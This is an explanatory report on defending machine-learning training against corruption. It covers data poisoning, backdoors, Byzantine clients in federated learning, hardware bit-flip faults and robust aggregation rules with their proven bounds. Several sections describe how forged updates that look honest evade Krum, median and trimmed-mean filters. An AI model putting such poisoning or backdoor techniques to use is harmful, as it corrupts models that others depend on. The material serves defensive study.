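# Outlier removal, adversarial training and cryptographic protocols as defences against corrupted machine learning training

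## What can go wrong in training, and what are the three defences?

A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from training, in which a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit a set of examples. Anyone who can interfere with the examples, the adjustments or the computer can change how the model behaves. Computer scientists have proposed three families of algorithm against such interference. Filters discard contributions that lie far from the rest. Adversarial training feeds the model inputs altered to mislead it, so that it learns to withstand them. Cryptographic protocols let one party check another party's contribution, or a whole training run, without trusting that party. *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing*, a survey by Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi (2022, revised 2024), groups the defences this way. The capabilities of each family depend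 on where the corruption enters, so this report describes the training process first.

### Gradient descent and federated learning

*SoK* (Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues, 2021), a survey of machine-learning governance, describes how training ordinarily works. The developer has a dataset of inputs, such as photographs, each with a label giving the right answer. A loss function measures how badly the model's outputs fit the labels. A common loss function for classification is cross-entropy, which grows as the model gives a lower probability to the right label.

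One step of training goes as follows. The computer draws a random batch of examples, runs the model on them and works out the loss. It then works out the gradient, which gives for each weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Finally it moves every weight a short way in the opposite direction:

new weight = old weight − η × gradient

The factor η is the learning rate, a small number that the developer chooses. If the gradient for a weight is 4 and η is 0.01, the weight falls by 0.04. The computer repeats this step many times with fresh batches, a procedure called gradient descent. Afterwards the developer measures accuracy on a holdout set, which contains examples not used in training.

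None of these steps checks whether an example has been corrupted. A photograph with a false label produces a gradient like any other, and that gradient changes the weights.

Several machines can share the work of training a model. Mobile phones, for example, hold data that could improve text entry or speech recognition, but the data are often too private or too bulky to send to a data centre. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) at Google proposed leaving the data on the phones and called the approach federated learning. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of hospitals that want a joint model without exchanging patient records.

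A round of federated learning has three steps. A server sends the current weights to the clients, the machines or organisations that hold the data, or to a random subset of them. Each client runs gradient descent on its own examples and sends back an update: the change to the weights, or the gradient behind it. The server then turns the many updates into one by an aggregation rule, most simply the mean, and applies the result to the shared model. (In some systems the client returns its complete new weights. For the rules that Fang and colleagues study, this comes to the same thing.)

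Even when clients keep their data, the updates they send can reveal something about the examples used to compute them. Many designs therefore add secure aggregation, a protocol in which clients mask their updates so that the server can recover only the sum. *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) points out that the server then cannot audit individual updates, because it cannot see them.

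### Three places where corruption enters

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the resulting model misbehaves. The attacker is someone who supplies, collects or labels examples. This person can easily be an outsider because, as Chandrasekaran and colleagues note, the party that gathers the data need not build or own the model. The attacker controls only some of the examples, and the training code runs as its author intended. In federated learning, the attacker controls even less and can poison only the datasets on clients under its control.

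A client can send a made-up update without using any training examples. Researchers call a client that may send anything, through malice or a fault, a Byzantine client. If the server combines updates by taking their plain mean, one Byzantine client can move the result to any number it likes. Suppose ten clients report on a single weight, and the nine honest ones all send 1. If the tenth sends −59, the mean is −5.

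Fang and colleagues assume that such an attacker controls some of the clients, either by breaking into real ones or by registering fake ones. They limit its share to fewer than half, since they say manipulation would be easy with half or more. The attacker knows the code, data and models on its own clients, and may or may not know the server's aggregation rule. In the worst case, it also knows the data and models of every honest client. The researchers consider this case of limited practical relevance and use it to estimate an upper bound on the damage. Forging updates gives an attacker more freedom than poisoning data, because poisoned examples must pass through the gradient calculation, which restricts the updates they can produce.

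**The execution of the run** is open to attack by the party that does the computing, or by someone who has taken over its machines. The attacker might be a cloud provider, the operator of a federated server or an intruder with control of the operating system. It can skip steps, swap the data, change the weights between steps or return a different model from the one that training produced. *EIFL* (Liao, Li and Wang, 2026) deals with a server that returns a tampered global model to its clients. Very small interventions can be enough. Mo and colleagues mention earlier work in which an attacker lowered a model's accuracy by interfering only with the order in which the processor scheduled parallel threads.

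Researchers disagree on how far to trust the server. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues assume that its operator may try to spy on clients' updates but will not knowingly let bad ones through, because the operator wants a sound model. That seems reasonable when a company is training its own product, but less so when clients depend on a server that somebody else runs, which is the case Liao and colleagues start from.

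The distinction between the three places matters for judging defences because protecting one can leave another exposed. A client that trains faithfully on poisoned data sends a correctly computed but harmful update, so a check on the computation alone will not catch it. A clean dataset also doesn't help if the machine that should train on it does something else.

### Lost accuracy, backdoors and adversarial examples

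Attackers also have different goals. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a standard taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates violations of availability from violations of integrity. Roughly, a violation of availability stops the model from being useful, while a violation of integrity leaves it useful but makes it give wrong answers where the attacker wants them. Model poisoning, which includes forged updates, appears under both.

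An attack on availability lowers a model's accuracy on inputs in general, for example by flipping the labels on a share of the training examples. Fang and colleagues consider attacks with this goal and describe the result as a denial of service, in which a competitor's model becomes too inaccurate to use. A developer with a clean holdout set will at least see the accuracy fall, even if the cause remains unclear.

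A backdoor is a behaviour planted in training that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The trigger can be a faint pattern in an image, or a particular word, sentence or writing style in text (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*). The model keeps its normal accuracy on inputs without the trigger, so a holdout set gives the developer no warning unless it happens to contain triggers. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also describe targeted poisoning, which makes the model misclassify particular inputs without any trigger. A holdout test could catch this poisoning only if it included those inputs.

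Much of the confusion in this area comes from conflating poisoning with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. The attacker alters these inputs at test time, after training is over, and needs no access to the training data. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) uses a common formal definition, in which the attacker starts from a correctly labelled input *x* and looks for an *x′* that the model misclassifies, where no component of *x′* differs from *x* by more than a limit ε. In the paper's experiments on photographs, ε was 16/256 of the full brightness range. Within that limit, a simple attack using just one gradient calculation raised the error rate of Inception v3, an ordinary image classifier, to 69.6 per cent.

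That classifier's weakness arose from uncorrupted training, and the attacker found it afterwards by examining the finished model. With a backdoor, the attacker picks the trigger first and then uses training to make the model respond to it. A user might not be able to tell the two apart, since in both cases someone alters an input and the model gives a wrong answer. A defender has to distinguish them, because a method that makes a model steadier under small changes to its inputs does not necessarily keep bad examples or forged updates out of its training.

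### The survey's three families

Mo and colleagues discuss the three families of defence together when explaining why the integrity of training is hard to protect. They trace the difficulty to the lack of a full theory of what happens inside gradient descent. A trained network is a long list of numbers, and inspecting any one of them won't reveal whether it came from honest training. The only sure test they see is to run the training again with the same settings and compare the results, which doubles the computation.

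The survey then lists, in a single sentence, three algorithmic ways to ease the problem: removing outliers, further training on adversarial inputs, and cryptographic protocols. It calls the outliers "unreasonable bits", but "suspicious parts of updates" would be closer. Some filters throw out a client's whole update, and others drop the most extreme values that clients report for each weight. Both work on larger units than binary digits, which the survey covers elsewhere when it discusses an attacker who changes one bit of a weight.

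Outlier removal checks whether an update resembles the others, because a server can't tell directly whether it is sound. This works only to the extent that honest updates resemble each other and harmful ones don't resemble them. Adversarial training doesn't check whether weights are sound, but tries to produce a model that behaves well under attack. Cryptographic protocols come closest to the survey's own test. The most ambitious ones prove that given weights result from a stated procedure on fixed data, so the verifier doesn't have to repeat the training. More modest protocols show only that an update satisfies a published condition, such as a limit on its size, so their value depends on how good that condition is.

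The survey cites one work for each family of defences, and some of these citations support the defence better than others. For outlier removal, it cites Fang and colleagues, whose paper mainly presents an attack on aggregation rules of this type; the defences they try themselves succeed in some cases and fail in others. For adversarial training, it cites Tramèr and colleagues, whose threat model and experiments concern inputs altered at test time. Neither citation shows that the defence works against corrupted training. The defences may still work, but other evidence is needed to show it. For cryptographic protocols, the survey cites Roy Chowdhury and colleagues. This citation fits much better, because their system, EIFFeL, lets a server enforce a check on each update while the update stays masked.

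### Trusted hardware as an alternative

The survey's main subject is the trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a processor whose code and memory the machine's owner cannot alter or read. Before running the software loaded there, the processor measures it and signs the measurement with a key stored in the chip. A distant user can compare the signed report with a known good version to confirm that the promised training code is running, even if an attacker controls the operating system. Early versions of Intel's SGX, one widely used design, offered only 128 megabytes of protected memory, and swapping data in and out to get round this limit can slow machine learning by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Newer server processors offer up to 512 gigabytes. Another way to reduce the load is to re-run only a random sample of the training rounds inside the protected area. Mo and colleagues report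 that in one such scheme a cheat who had done 90 per cent of the rounds honestly had only a 1 per cent chance of escaping detection. (By simple arithmetic, if one round in ten is false, 44 independent random checks will miss every false round with probability 0.9⁴⁴, or about 1 per cent.) These methods protect the training run but not the data, which are created earlier and elsewhere, so the isolated code will still train on poisoned examples. A sensor can sign its readings to show that no one changed them later, but Mo and colleagues see two remaining gaps: people usually write the labels outside any protected hardware, and an attacker can stage a misleading scene in front of a sensor that works perfectly.

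## How does a server discard unreasonable updates, and what does that guarantee?

To remove outliers, the server only has to change its aggregation rule so that a few extreme updates can't determine the result. This requires no special hardware and no changes to the clients. Mathematicians have worked out how much error such a rule can let through, which depends heavily on how much the honest clients' updates differ from one another.

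### Why the mean fails

Suppose seven clients each send an update for a single weight. Five are honest and send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The other two are Byzantine and both send 100. The mean of the honest values is 1.0, but the mean of all seven is 29.3, so the server moves the weight almost thirty times as far as it should.

If the server instead sorts the seven values and takes the middle one, the median, it gets 1.1. It can also drop the two highest and the two lowest values and average the remaining three, which gives 1.1 again. Both answers are off by 0.1, and neither would change if the Byzantine clients sent a million instead of 100.

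Giving some clients more weight than others doesn't protect the mean from corrupted updates. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that one Byzantine client can dictate the result of any rule that multiplies the updates by fixed non-zero numbers and adds them up. If the client knows what the others sent, it can calculate the update to send by subtracting their weighted total from the result it wants and dividing by its own weight.

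### Flipped bits and faulty processors

A hardware fault can produce an update as extreme as 100 without any attacker. Computers often store a number in 32 bits: one for the sign, eight for an exponent that sets the scale, and 23 for a fraction that sets the digits. If a fault flips the top exponent bit of 0.5, the number becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸. If it flips the last fraction bit instead, the number changes by about 6 × 10⁻⁸, which is too small to notice.

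*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula for exponent bits. Flipping bit *j*, counting from zero, multiplies the number by 2 to the power 2ʲ if the bit was 0 and divides it by the same factor if the bit was 1. For the top bit, *j* is 7 and the factor is 2¹²⁸. Small gradients have more zeros among their exponent bits, so a flip is more likely to enlarge them. Xia and colleagues therefore multiply the loss by a power of two during training, which moves the gradients into a range where the flips that matter most shrink them instead. A gradient that is far too small has little effect on the update.

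Silent data corruption is a wrong result that raises no error signal. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) deliberately caused it while training a small language model. They flipped chosen bits during matrix multiplications in one training step out of ten, far more often than real hardware fails, and examined the model after 1,000 steps. Only flips in exponent bits had a measurable effect. When the flips occurred during gradient computation, the length of the gradient, normally about 2, reached between 100 and 10¹⁹ in some runs and infinity in a few.

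Companies see such faults in production. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a technical report on a family of language models, describes a system that immediately repeats any training step with suspicious measurements and compares checksums from each processor. Google repeated about 0.25 per cent of the steps, and 6 per cent of those repeats, or roughly one in 6,700 of all steps, involved real hardware corruption.

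In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 faulty graphics processors from ByteDance's clusters. Standard stress tests missed more than 60 per cent of defective devices. Only a quarter of the faults showed up before deployment, and 40 per cent appeared about a year into service. In one incident, engineers started ten runs from the same saved model, and the loss jumped suddenly in at least six of them, at different steps. Some of the faulty processors made enormous errors, but one was typically off by less than a thousandth.

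Small errors like that are hard for a filter to handle. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, trained models on 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests and compared every gradient with the one from a healthy machine. The difference never exceeded 5.1 per cent of the correct gradient's length. The weights still drifted away from the healthy machine's, while the training loss looked the same. In a second experiment, they trained a finished model further on a question-answering task. One faulty machine produced a loss spike near the end, and its model scored zero on a test where the healthy machine's model scored about 91 per cent.

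A median across machines would easily deal with a value of 10³⁸, but probably not with a 5 per cent error, because honest machines working on different batches of examples usually disagree by more than that. A company that owns all the machines can do better by repeating the calculation and comparing the answers exactly. Xia and colleagues use both methods: they compare the size of each machine's intermediate results with the median of the other machines', and they recompute one part of the network where errors become hard to detect but still do lasting damage. In their tests this added between 1.65 and 6.76 per cent to the running time. A federated server lacks the clients' data, so it can only compare clients with one another.

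### The rules step by step

From here on, *n* clients send an update in a round, *f* of them are Byzantine, and the model has *d* weights.

The server computes the coordinate-wise median one weight at a time. For each weight, it sorts the *n* values the clients sent and keeps the middle one, or the average of the middle two if *n* is even. It then combines the *d* medians into one update, which may not match any client's update.

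The trimmed mean also works weight by weight. The server drops the *f* highest and the *f* lowest values and averages the other *n* − 2*f*. A Byzantine value survives only if it lies between honest ones. The server has dropped *f* values above it, and at most *f* − 1 of those came from other Byzantine clients, so at least one came from an honest client. The same argument applies to the values below it. The defence can fail if *f* is too low. If the server in the example had expected only one Byzantine client and dropped one value at each end, one of the 100s would have stayed in and the result would have been 20.84.

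Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, compares whole updates instead of single weights. In the version that later papers analyse, the server does the following:

1. For every pair of updates, it computes the squared distance: the difference for each weight, squared and added up over all *d* weights.
2. For each update, it adds up the squared distances to the *n* − *f* − 1 nearest other updates. The total is that update's score.
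3. It adopts the update with the lowest score and ignores all the rest.

With seven clients and *f* = 2, each score covers the four nearest neighbours. The value 1.0 has a score of 0.10, 0.9 and 1.1 each have 0.15, and 0.8 and 1.2 each have 0.30. Each 100 is at distance zero from the other, but its other three neighbours come from honest clients, so its score is more than 29,000. The server adopts 1.0 because it has the lowest score.

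Blanchard and colleagues showed that two colluding clients can defeat a simpler rule that scores each update by its distance to all the others. Suppose that, in the example, one Byzantine client sends 595 and the other sends 100. The mean of all seven values is then exactly 100. The mean is always the point with the smallest total squared distance to a set of values, so the server would adopt 100. Krum ignores the updates farthest from the one it is scoring, so sending 595 no longer helps get the other client's 100 chosen.

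The original Krum counted one neighbour fewer, and its proof needed 2*f* + 2 < *n*. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) changed the count and extended the tolerance to any *f* below *n*/2.

Krum discards every update but one, including those from the other honest clients. MultiKrum uses the same scores but averages the *m* lowest-scoring updates, so Krum is MultiKrum with *m* = 1. In the seven-client example with *m* = 5, the server averages the five honest values and gets 1.0.

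Bulyan combines the two approaches. The server first selects candidate updates as Krum does, then takes a trimmed average of each weight across them (Shome and Eiers, 2026, *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*). The second stage makes sense because the distance between two updates with millions of weights can look normal even when one of those weights is badly wrong.

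The table gives the computing costs. The notation O(*nd*) means that the number of operations grows in proportion to *n* times *d*.

| Rule | What the server uses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | the average of all updates | O(*nd*) |
| Coordinate-wise median | the middle value for each weight | O(*nd* log *n*) with sorting |
| Trimmed mean | the average of the middle *n* − 2*f* values for each weight | O(*nd* log *n*) with sorting |
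| Krum | the one update with the lowest score | O(*n*²(*d* + log *n*)) |
| MultiKrum | the average of the *m* updates with the lowest scores | O(*n*²(*d* + log *n*)) |
| Bulyan | a trimmed average of candidates selected by score | about O(*n*²*d*) if *d* is much larger than *n* and the server reuses the distances |

The square of *n* appears because Krum compares every pair of updates. With 100 clients and a billion weights, there are 4,950 pairs, so Krum needs about 5 × 10¹² squared differences, roughly fifty times the number of additions needed to compute the mean. This much computation is tolerable with 100 clients, but less so with tens of thousands.

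All of these rules except the median also need a value for *f*, which a real server has to guess. Shome and Eiers propose a rule that avoids this guess. Their server puts each update through a lossy compressor, a program that saves space by discarding detail, and measures how the update changes. It gives less weight to clients whose measurements lie far from the majority's and then takes a weighted median. With 9 malicious clients out of 25, this rule had the best final accuracy in 7 of 18 combinations of dataset and attack, and came within 1.7 percentage points of the best in the others. In these tests, all the clients' data came from the same distribution, which is the easy case for any method that looks for outliers.

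### Measuring robustness with one number

The seven-client example shows that the median can be off by 0.1, but another set of values might produce a larger error. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, define a robustness coefficient that covers every possible set of updates:

κ\*(F) = sup [ ‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ÷ ( (1/|S|) × Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖² ) ]

F is the aggregation rule, and x₁ to xₙ are the updates that the server receives. S is a group of |S| = *n* − *f* clients that might be the honest ones, and x̄ is the mean of their updates. The sum Σ runs over the clients in S, and the double bars denote the length of a vector. The numerator is therefore the squared error of the rule, and the denominator is the variance of the honest updates. The supremum, written "sup", is the worst case over all possible updates and all possible choices of S. It covers every choice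 of S because the server doesn't know which clients are honest, so its result has to lie near the mean of every group that could be.

In the seven-client example, the squared error of the median is 0.01 and the variance of the honest values is 0.02, a ratio of 0.5. For the plain mean, the ratio is about 40,000 and grows without limit as the false values grow, so the plain mean's coefficient is infinite.

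No rule can reach zero once there are Byzantine clients. Bareilles and colleagues state a lower bound for all rules:

κ\* ≥ *f* / (*n* − 2*f*)

An example with ten clients, two of them Byzantine, shows where this comes from. Suppose eight clients send 0 and two send 1. If the two that sent 1 are Byzantine, the honest values have zero variance, so any answer other than 0 makes the ratio infinite. The server can't tell which clients are Byzantine, so it must answer 0. But if two of the clients that sent 0 are Byzantine, the honest values are six 0s and two 1s, with a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.1875. Answering 0 then gives a squared error of 0.0625, which is one third of the variance. This matches 2/(10 − 4), and no rule can guarantee a lower ratio when *n* = 10 and *f* = 2.

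### Krum and MultiKrum compared

For Krum, Bareilles and colleagues prove an upper bound of (√2 + 1)² × (*n* − *f*)/(*n* − 2*f*). With ten clients, two of them Byzantine, this is about 7.8, slightly tighter than the 8 given by the earlier bound of 6 × (*n* − *f*)/(*n* − 2*f*).

They also prove that Krum's coefficient is at least 1 in this case. Suppose six clients send 0 and four send 1, with both Byzantine clients among the six. The honest clients are split evenly, so their mean is 0.5 and their variance is 0.25. The 0s have more close neighbours, so the server adopts 0, and the squared error is 0.25, equal to the variance. No client has sent an extreme value, since the Byzantine clients sent the same value as half of the honest ones.

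MultiKrum's upper bound depends on how many updates the server averages. When *m* is small it equals Krum's, and otherwise it is

(*n* − *f*)/(*n* − 2*f*) × ( √((*n* − 2*f*)/*m*) + √(2*f*/*m*) + *f*/*m* )²

With *n* = 10 and *f* = 2, the bound stays at 7.8 up to *m* = 4, starts to fall at *m* = 5 and reaches about 4.4 at *m* = 8, the largest value the theorem allows. When Byzantine clients are very rare, the bound starts to fall once *m* exceeds about 17 per cent of *n*.

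The lower bound for *m* = *n* − *f* is 4*f*/(*n* − 2*f*) when *n* > 3*f*, which is 1.33 in the example. The unfavourable case has two honest clients at −1, six honest clients at 0 and two Byzantine clients just below 1. The server drops the honest pair at −1 because it is slightly farther from the six at 0 than the Byzantine pair is. The server then gets an average of about 0.25, while the honest mean is −0.25.

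So Krum's coefficient lies between 1 and 7.8, and MultiKrum's between 1.33 and about 4.4. MultiKrum has the better guarantee, but because the ranges overlap, the bounds alone don't establish that it is more robust in this case. Bareilles and colleagues cite stronger evidence from several empirical comparisons, including some by Blanchard and colleagues, in which MultiKrum did better than Krum on both robustness and training speed.

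Bareilles and colleagues can fairly claim the first bound on this coefficient. They call their result the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, but that needs qualifying because *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* had already proved a guarantee for a slightly altered MultiKrum under a different definition of robustness.

Tight bounds for the median and the trimmed mean remain an open problem. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) gives upper bounds up to constant factors. The bound for the trimmed mean shrinks towards zero as Byzantine clients become rarer, but the bounds for the median and Krum don't, because these rules can miss the honest mean even when every client is honest. For example, if five honest clients send 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, the median is 0 and the mean is 0.4.

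Allouah and colleagues propose a remedy, nearest neighbour mixing. Before applying any rule, the server replaces each update with the average of its *n* − *f* nearest updates, itself included. In the seven-client example, each of the five honest values becomes 1.0 and each 100 becomes about 40.7. The median of the new values is 1.0, exactly the honest mean. With this step, the guarantees for the median and Krum also improve as *f*/*n* falls, but the server must compute all the pairwise distances.

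### What the coefficient implies for training

An error in one round would matter little if later rounds corrected it. Allouah and colleagues prove how much of it can remain. Their theorem assumes that each honest client computes its gradient on all its data, and that the server uses a suitable learning rate and finally picks the model from the round with the shortest combined update. For that model,

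‖gradient‖² ≤ 4κG² + C/T

The gradient is that of the honest clients' average loss. When it is zero, no small change to the weights would reduce that loss, to a first approximation. κ is the robustness coefficient or any upper bound on it, T is the number of rounds, and C is a constant that depends on the starting loss and on how abruptly the gradients can change. G² is an upper bound on the variance of the honest clients' gradients, so it measures how much their data differ.

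More training shrinks C/T but doesn't change 4κG². With ten clients, two of them Byzantine, this second term is about 31G² under Krum's upper bound and about 18G² under MultiKrum's. A rule that reached the universal lower bound would reduce it to 1.3G². Krum's bound therefore limits the final gradient's length only to about 5.6G. If the gradient is already shorter than that when training begins, the theorem doesn't guarantee any progress. These are worst cases, and real runs may go much better, but the guarantee is weak when clients hold very different data.

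Some of this loss is unavoidable. Allouah and colleagues cite an earlier proof that no learning algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient below a constant multiple of (*f*/*n*)G². The server can't distinguish a Byzantine client from an honest one with unusual data, such as a hospital that treats mostly rare diseases. A strict filter will tend to discard that hospital's updates, even though its data may be the most informative in the system.

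If all the honest clients have the same kind of data and compute exact gradients, G is zero and the model can get arbitrarily close to a point where the honest gradient is zero. In practice, clients use random batches, so even identical datasets produce different updates. Blanchard and colleagues' original proof for Krum covers this case, but it requires the random error to be small compared with the gradient. With ten clients, two of them Byzantine, the standard deviation of an honest update must be less than a sixth of the gradient's length. Quadrupling the batch size halves the standard deviation, but the gradient gets shorter as training approaches a good solution, which makes the condition harder to meet.

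Both results concern the average loss on the honest clients' data. A model can do well by that measure and still contain a backdoor.

### Why the honest clients must be in the majority

The universal lower bound rises steeply as the share of Byzantine clients approaches half. With ten clients, it is 0.125 for one Byzantine client, 0.33 for two, 0.75 for three and 2 for four. With five, the denominator is zero and no guarantee of this kind is possible.

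Suppose five clients send 0, five send 1, and either group could be the honest one. The right answer is 0 if the first group is honest and 1 if the second is. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so no formula can determine the right answer from them alone. The server would need outside information, such as its own clean dataset.

An honest majority among all registered clients isn't quite enough, because many federated systems draw a random subset in each round. Suppose that 20 per cent of a large population is Byzantine and the server draws ten clients at a time. On average two of them will be Byzantine, but if the server sets *f* to two, the binomial formula gives about 32 per cent of rounds with more Byzantine clients than *f* allows. In about 3 per cent of rounds, they will make up half or more of the clients drawn. The server can set *f* higher, which weakens the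 guarantee, or draw more clients per round, which gives it more updates to process. Neither helps against an attacker who can register fake clients freely, as Fang and colleagues allow, because that attacker can raise the Byzantine share of the whole population.

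## Why do some corrupted updates pass the filters?

The robustness coefficient limits how far the server's result can be from the honest mean, but not the direction of the error, so an attacker can push the model the same way in every round. A good filter removes extreme values or limits their effect, so updates that look honest can do as much damage as extreme ones, and sometimes more.

### Small errors in a chosen direction

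In the seven-client example, the five honest clients send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, with a mean of 1.0. Suppose the two Byzantine clients now both send 0.8 instead of 100. Neither value stands out, because an honest client also sent 0.8. But the median and trimmed mean of the seven values are both 0.9, which is below the honest mean.

Krum, counting four neighbours as before, also selects 0.9. That update is 0.1 away from each of the three 0.8s and the 1.0, so its score is 0.04, against 0.05 for each 0.8. The original Krum counts only three neighbours here, so it would select 0.8. MultiKrum, again counting four neighbours and averaging five updates, gives 0.86. The plain mean is about 0.94, which is closer to the honest mean than any filter's result.

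Two values of −100 would also have lowered the median to 0.9, but anyone looking at the updates would have noticed them. Krum and MultiKrum would have ignored −100 and returned 1.0, so the honest-looking value works better against these two rules.

An error of 0.1 only slows training while the honest mean is 1.0. The honest mean shrinks as the model approaches a good solution, but the clients' updates may differ as much as before. Suppose the honest clients now send −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and both Byzantine clients send −0.1. The honest mean is 0.1, but the median and the trimmed mean are both 0, so the weight stops moving too early. In the theorem of Allouah and colleagues, more training doesn't remove this kind of error. Where the loss hardly depends on a weight, honest gradients don't correct small errors, which can add up over many rounds.

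When a model has more weights, an attacker can make a larger total change to it without being filtered out. Suppose the honest values for each weight scatter around their mean with standard deviation σ. With a million weights, a typical honest update lies about 1,000σ from the mean, since distance grows with the square root of the number of weights. A false update that differs from the mean by σ in every weight lies just as far away, and none of its values is unusual.

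The honest clients' deviations point in unrelated directions and largely cancel when the server averages them, but Byzantine clients can all deviate in the same direction. With 80 honest clients and 20 Byzantine ones, random variation among the honest clients shifts the plain mean by about 90σ, and the Byzantine clients shift it by 200σ. A filter that can't tell the two groups apart does little to reduce the shift caused by the Byzantine clients.

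Differences between the clients' data make σ larger. If all honest clients sent the same update, almost any corrupted update would stand out. Fang and colleagues tested the effect of these differences by giving each group of clients a growing share of the examples with one particular label. The error rates of the median and the trimmed mean rose as the shares grew, with or without an attack.

### Two attacks from 2019

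In *A Little Is Enough* (2019), Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg presented an attack that keeps every false value within the range honest clients might plausibly send. Shome and Eiers included it in their 2026 tests, with 9 of 25 clients Byzantine. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the plain mean ended with 52 per cent accuracy, the trimmed mean with 40, the median with 35, and Krum and Bulyan with 24 each. The ranking was different on a set of clothing images, where the median reached 84 per cent and the plain mean only 55.

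Fang and colleagues fitted the attack to the aggregation rule. Their attacker estimates which way honest training would move each weight, then looks for updates that push the weights the other way as far as the rule allows. They tested it with 100 clients, of which the attacker controlled 20, and averaged 50 repetitions of each experiment. The table shows the percentage of test examples that neural networks got wrong without and with the attack. For these results, the attacker knew the aggregation rule but only the data and models on its own clients.

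| Dataset | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 11 → 75 | 6 → 14 | 6 → 28 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 16 → 90 | 10 → 26 | 9 → 21 |
| CH-MNIST (tissue samples) | 29 → 73 | 17 → 69 | 17 → 57 |
| Breast Cancer Wisconsin | 3 → 17 | 2 → 14 | 3 → 17 |

Random guessing among ten types of clothing is wrong 90 per cent of the time, so the Krum model had become useless. Krum did worst on three of the four datasets. Fang and colleagues suggest this is because Krum adopts a single client's update, so a false update that passes the filter becomes the whole result for that round.

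When the attacker also knew the honest clients' data and models, the trimmed mean's error on MNIST rose from 14 to 23 per cent. Cruder attacks did much less damage. When the same 20 clients flipped their labels and then trained normally, Krum's error on MNIST didn't rise.

This is consistent with the proofs for these rules. The proofs that Fang and colleagues discuss show how the error shrinks as the number of clients and the amount of data increase, but they leave out constant factors that can matter a great deal in a real system.

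An operator would have had trouble noticing the attack, because the training error kept falling until the model settled. An alarm for sudden rises in error would not have gone off. Selecting the model from the round with the lowest test error helped only a little, and Krum's error on MNIST was still 69 per cent.

The attack was effective only when the attacker controlled more than about 10 to 15 per cent of the clients, and it depended partly on the attacker knowing the rule. In tests with logistic regression, a simpler type of model, an attack designed for the trimmed mean raised the median's error from 13 to 20 per cent but had no effect on Krum.

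### Two defences that test each update

Fang and colleagues also tried two defences of their own, which rank updates by their effect on the model instead of their distance from other updates. The server needs a small set of correctly labelled examples, 100 in their tests. For each client, it computes the combined model with and without that client's update and compares the two on these examples. It then removes the most harmful updates, as many as there could be Byzantine clients, and applies the usual aggregation rule to the rest. With 100 clients, the server computes about 100 extra combined models per round.

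Error Rate based Rejection measures an update's harm by the increase in wrong answers, while Loss Function based Rejection uses the increase in the loss. A third option removes every update that either method would remove.

In the logistic-regression test on MNIST, the attack designed for the trimmed mean raised that method's error from 12 to 23 per cent. The loss version of the defence brought the error back to 12 per cent, but the error-rate version only reduced it to 21. A likely reason is that one update among 100 often changes none of the 100 answers, while the loss changes with even a small shift in the model's confidence.

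Neither version protected Krum well against the attack designed for it, which had raised its error from 14 to 72 per cent. The error-rate version reduced the error to 62 per cent, the loss version to 58 and the two combined to 48. In some other cases the defences increased the error because they removed honest updates. For example, the median's error under the trimmed-mean attack rose from 19 to 25 per cent when the server used the error-rate version.

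The attacker in these tests didn't know about the extra check and didn't try to get round it, so the successful results may overstate how well it works. Fang and colleagues concluded that new defences were needed.

### How many clients can an attacker control?

An attack that needs 20 per cent of the clients matters only if someone can control that many. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that nobody realistically can in large systems. Two of its four authors work at Google, which uses federated learning in its Gboard phone keyboard. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25 per cent of the clients, as some papers assume, would control 250 million phones.

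Buying phones would cost an attacker about $25 each. Infecting other people's phones means evading security software and keeping up with frequent changes to the app. An attacker capable of this could make money more easily by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud. An insider at the company that makes the app might reach a large share of the phones, but could probably take over the server as well, and no aggregation rule protects against a compromised server.

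Shejwalkar and colleagues think an attacker could realistically make at most 0.01 per cent of clients send forged updates. They raise the limit to 0.1 per cent for poisoned data, because poisoning data doesn't require breaking into the phone's software. Both limits are informed estimates based on surveys and discussions with specialists. Shejwalkar and colleagues also assume that the operator keeps out fake accounts, whereas Fang and colleagues let the attacker register them.

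Even the plain mean still worked at these shares, though not always well. The table shows the resulting models' accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | No attack | Poisoned data, 0.1% of clients | Forged updates, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

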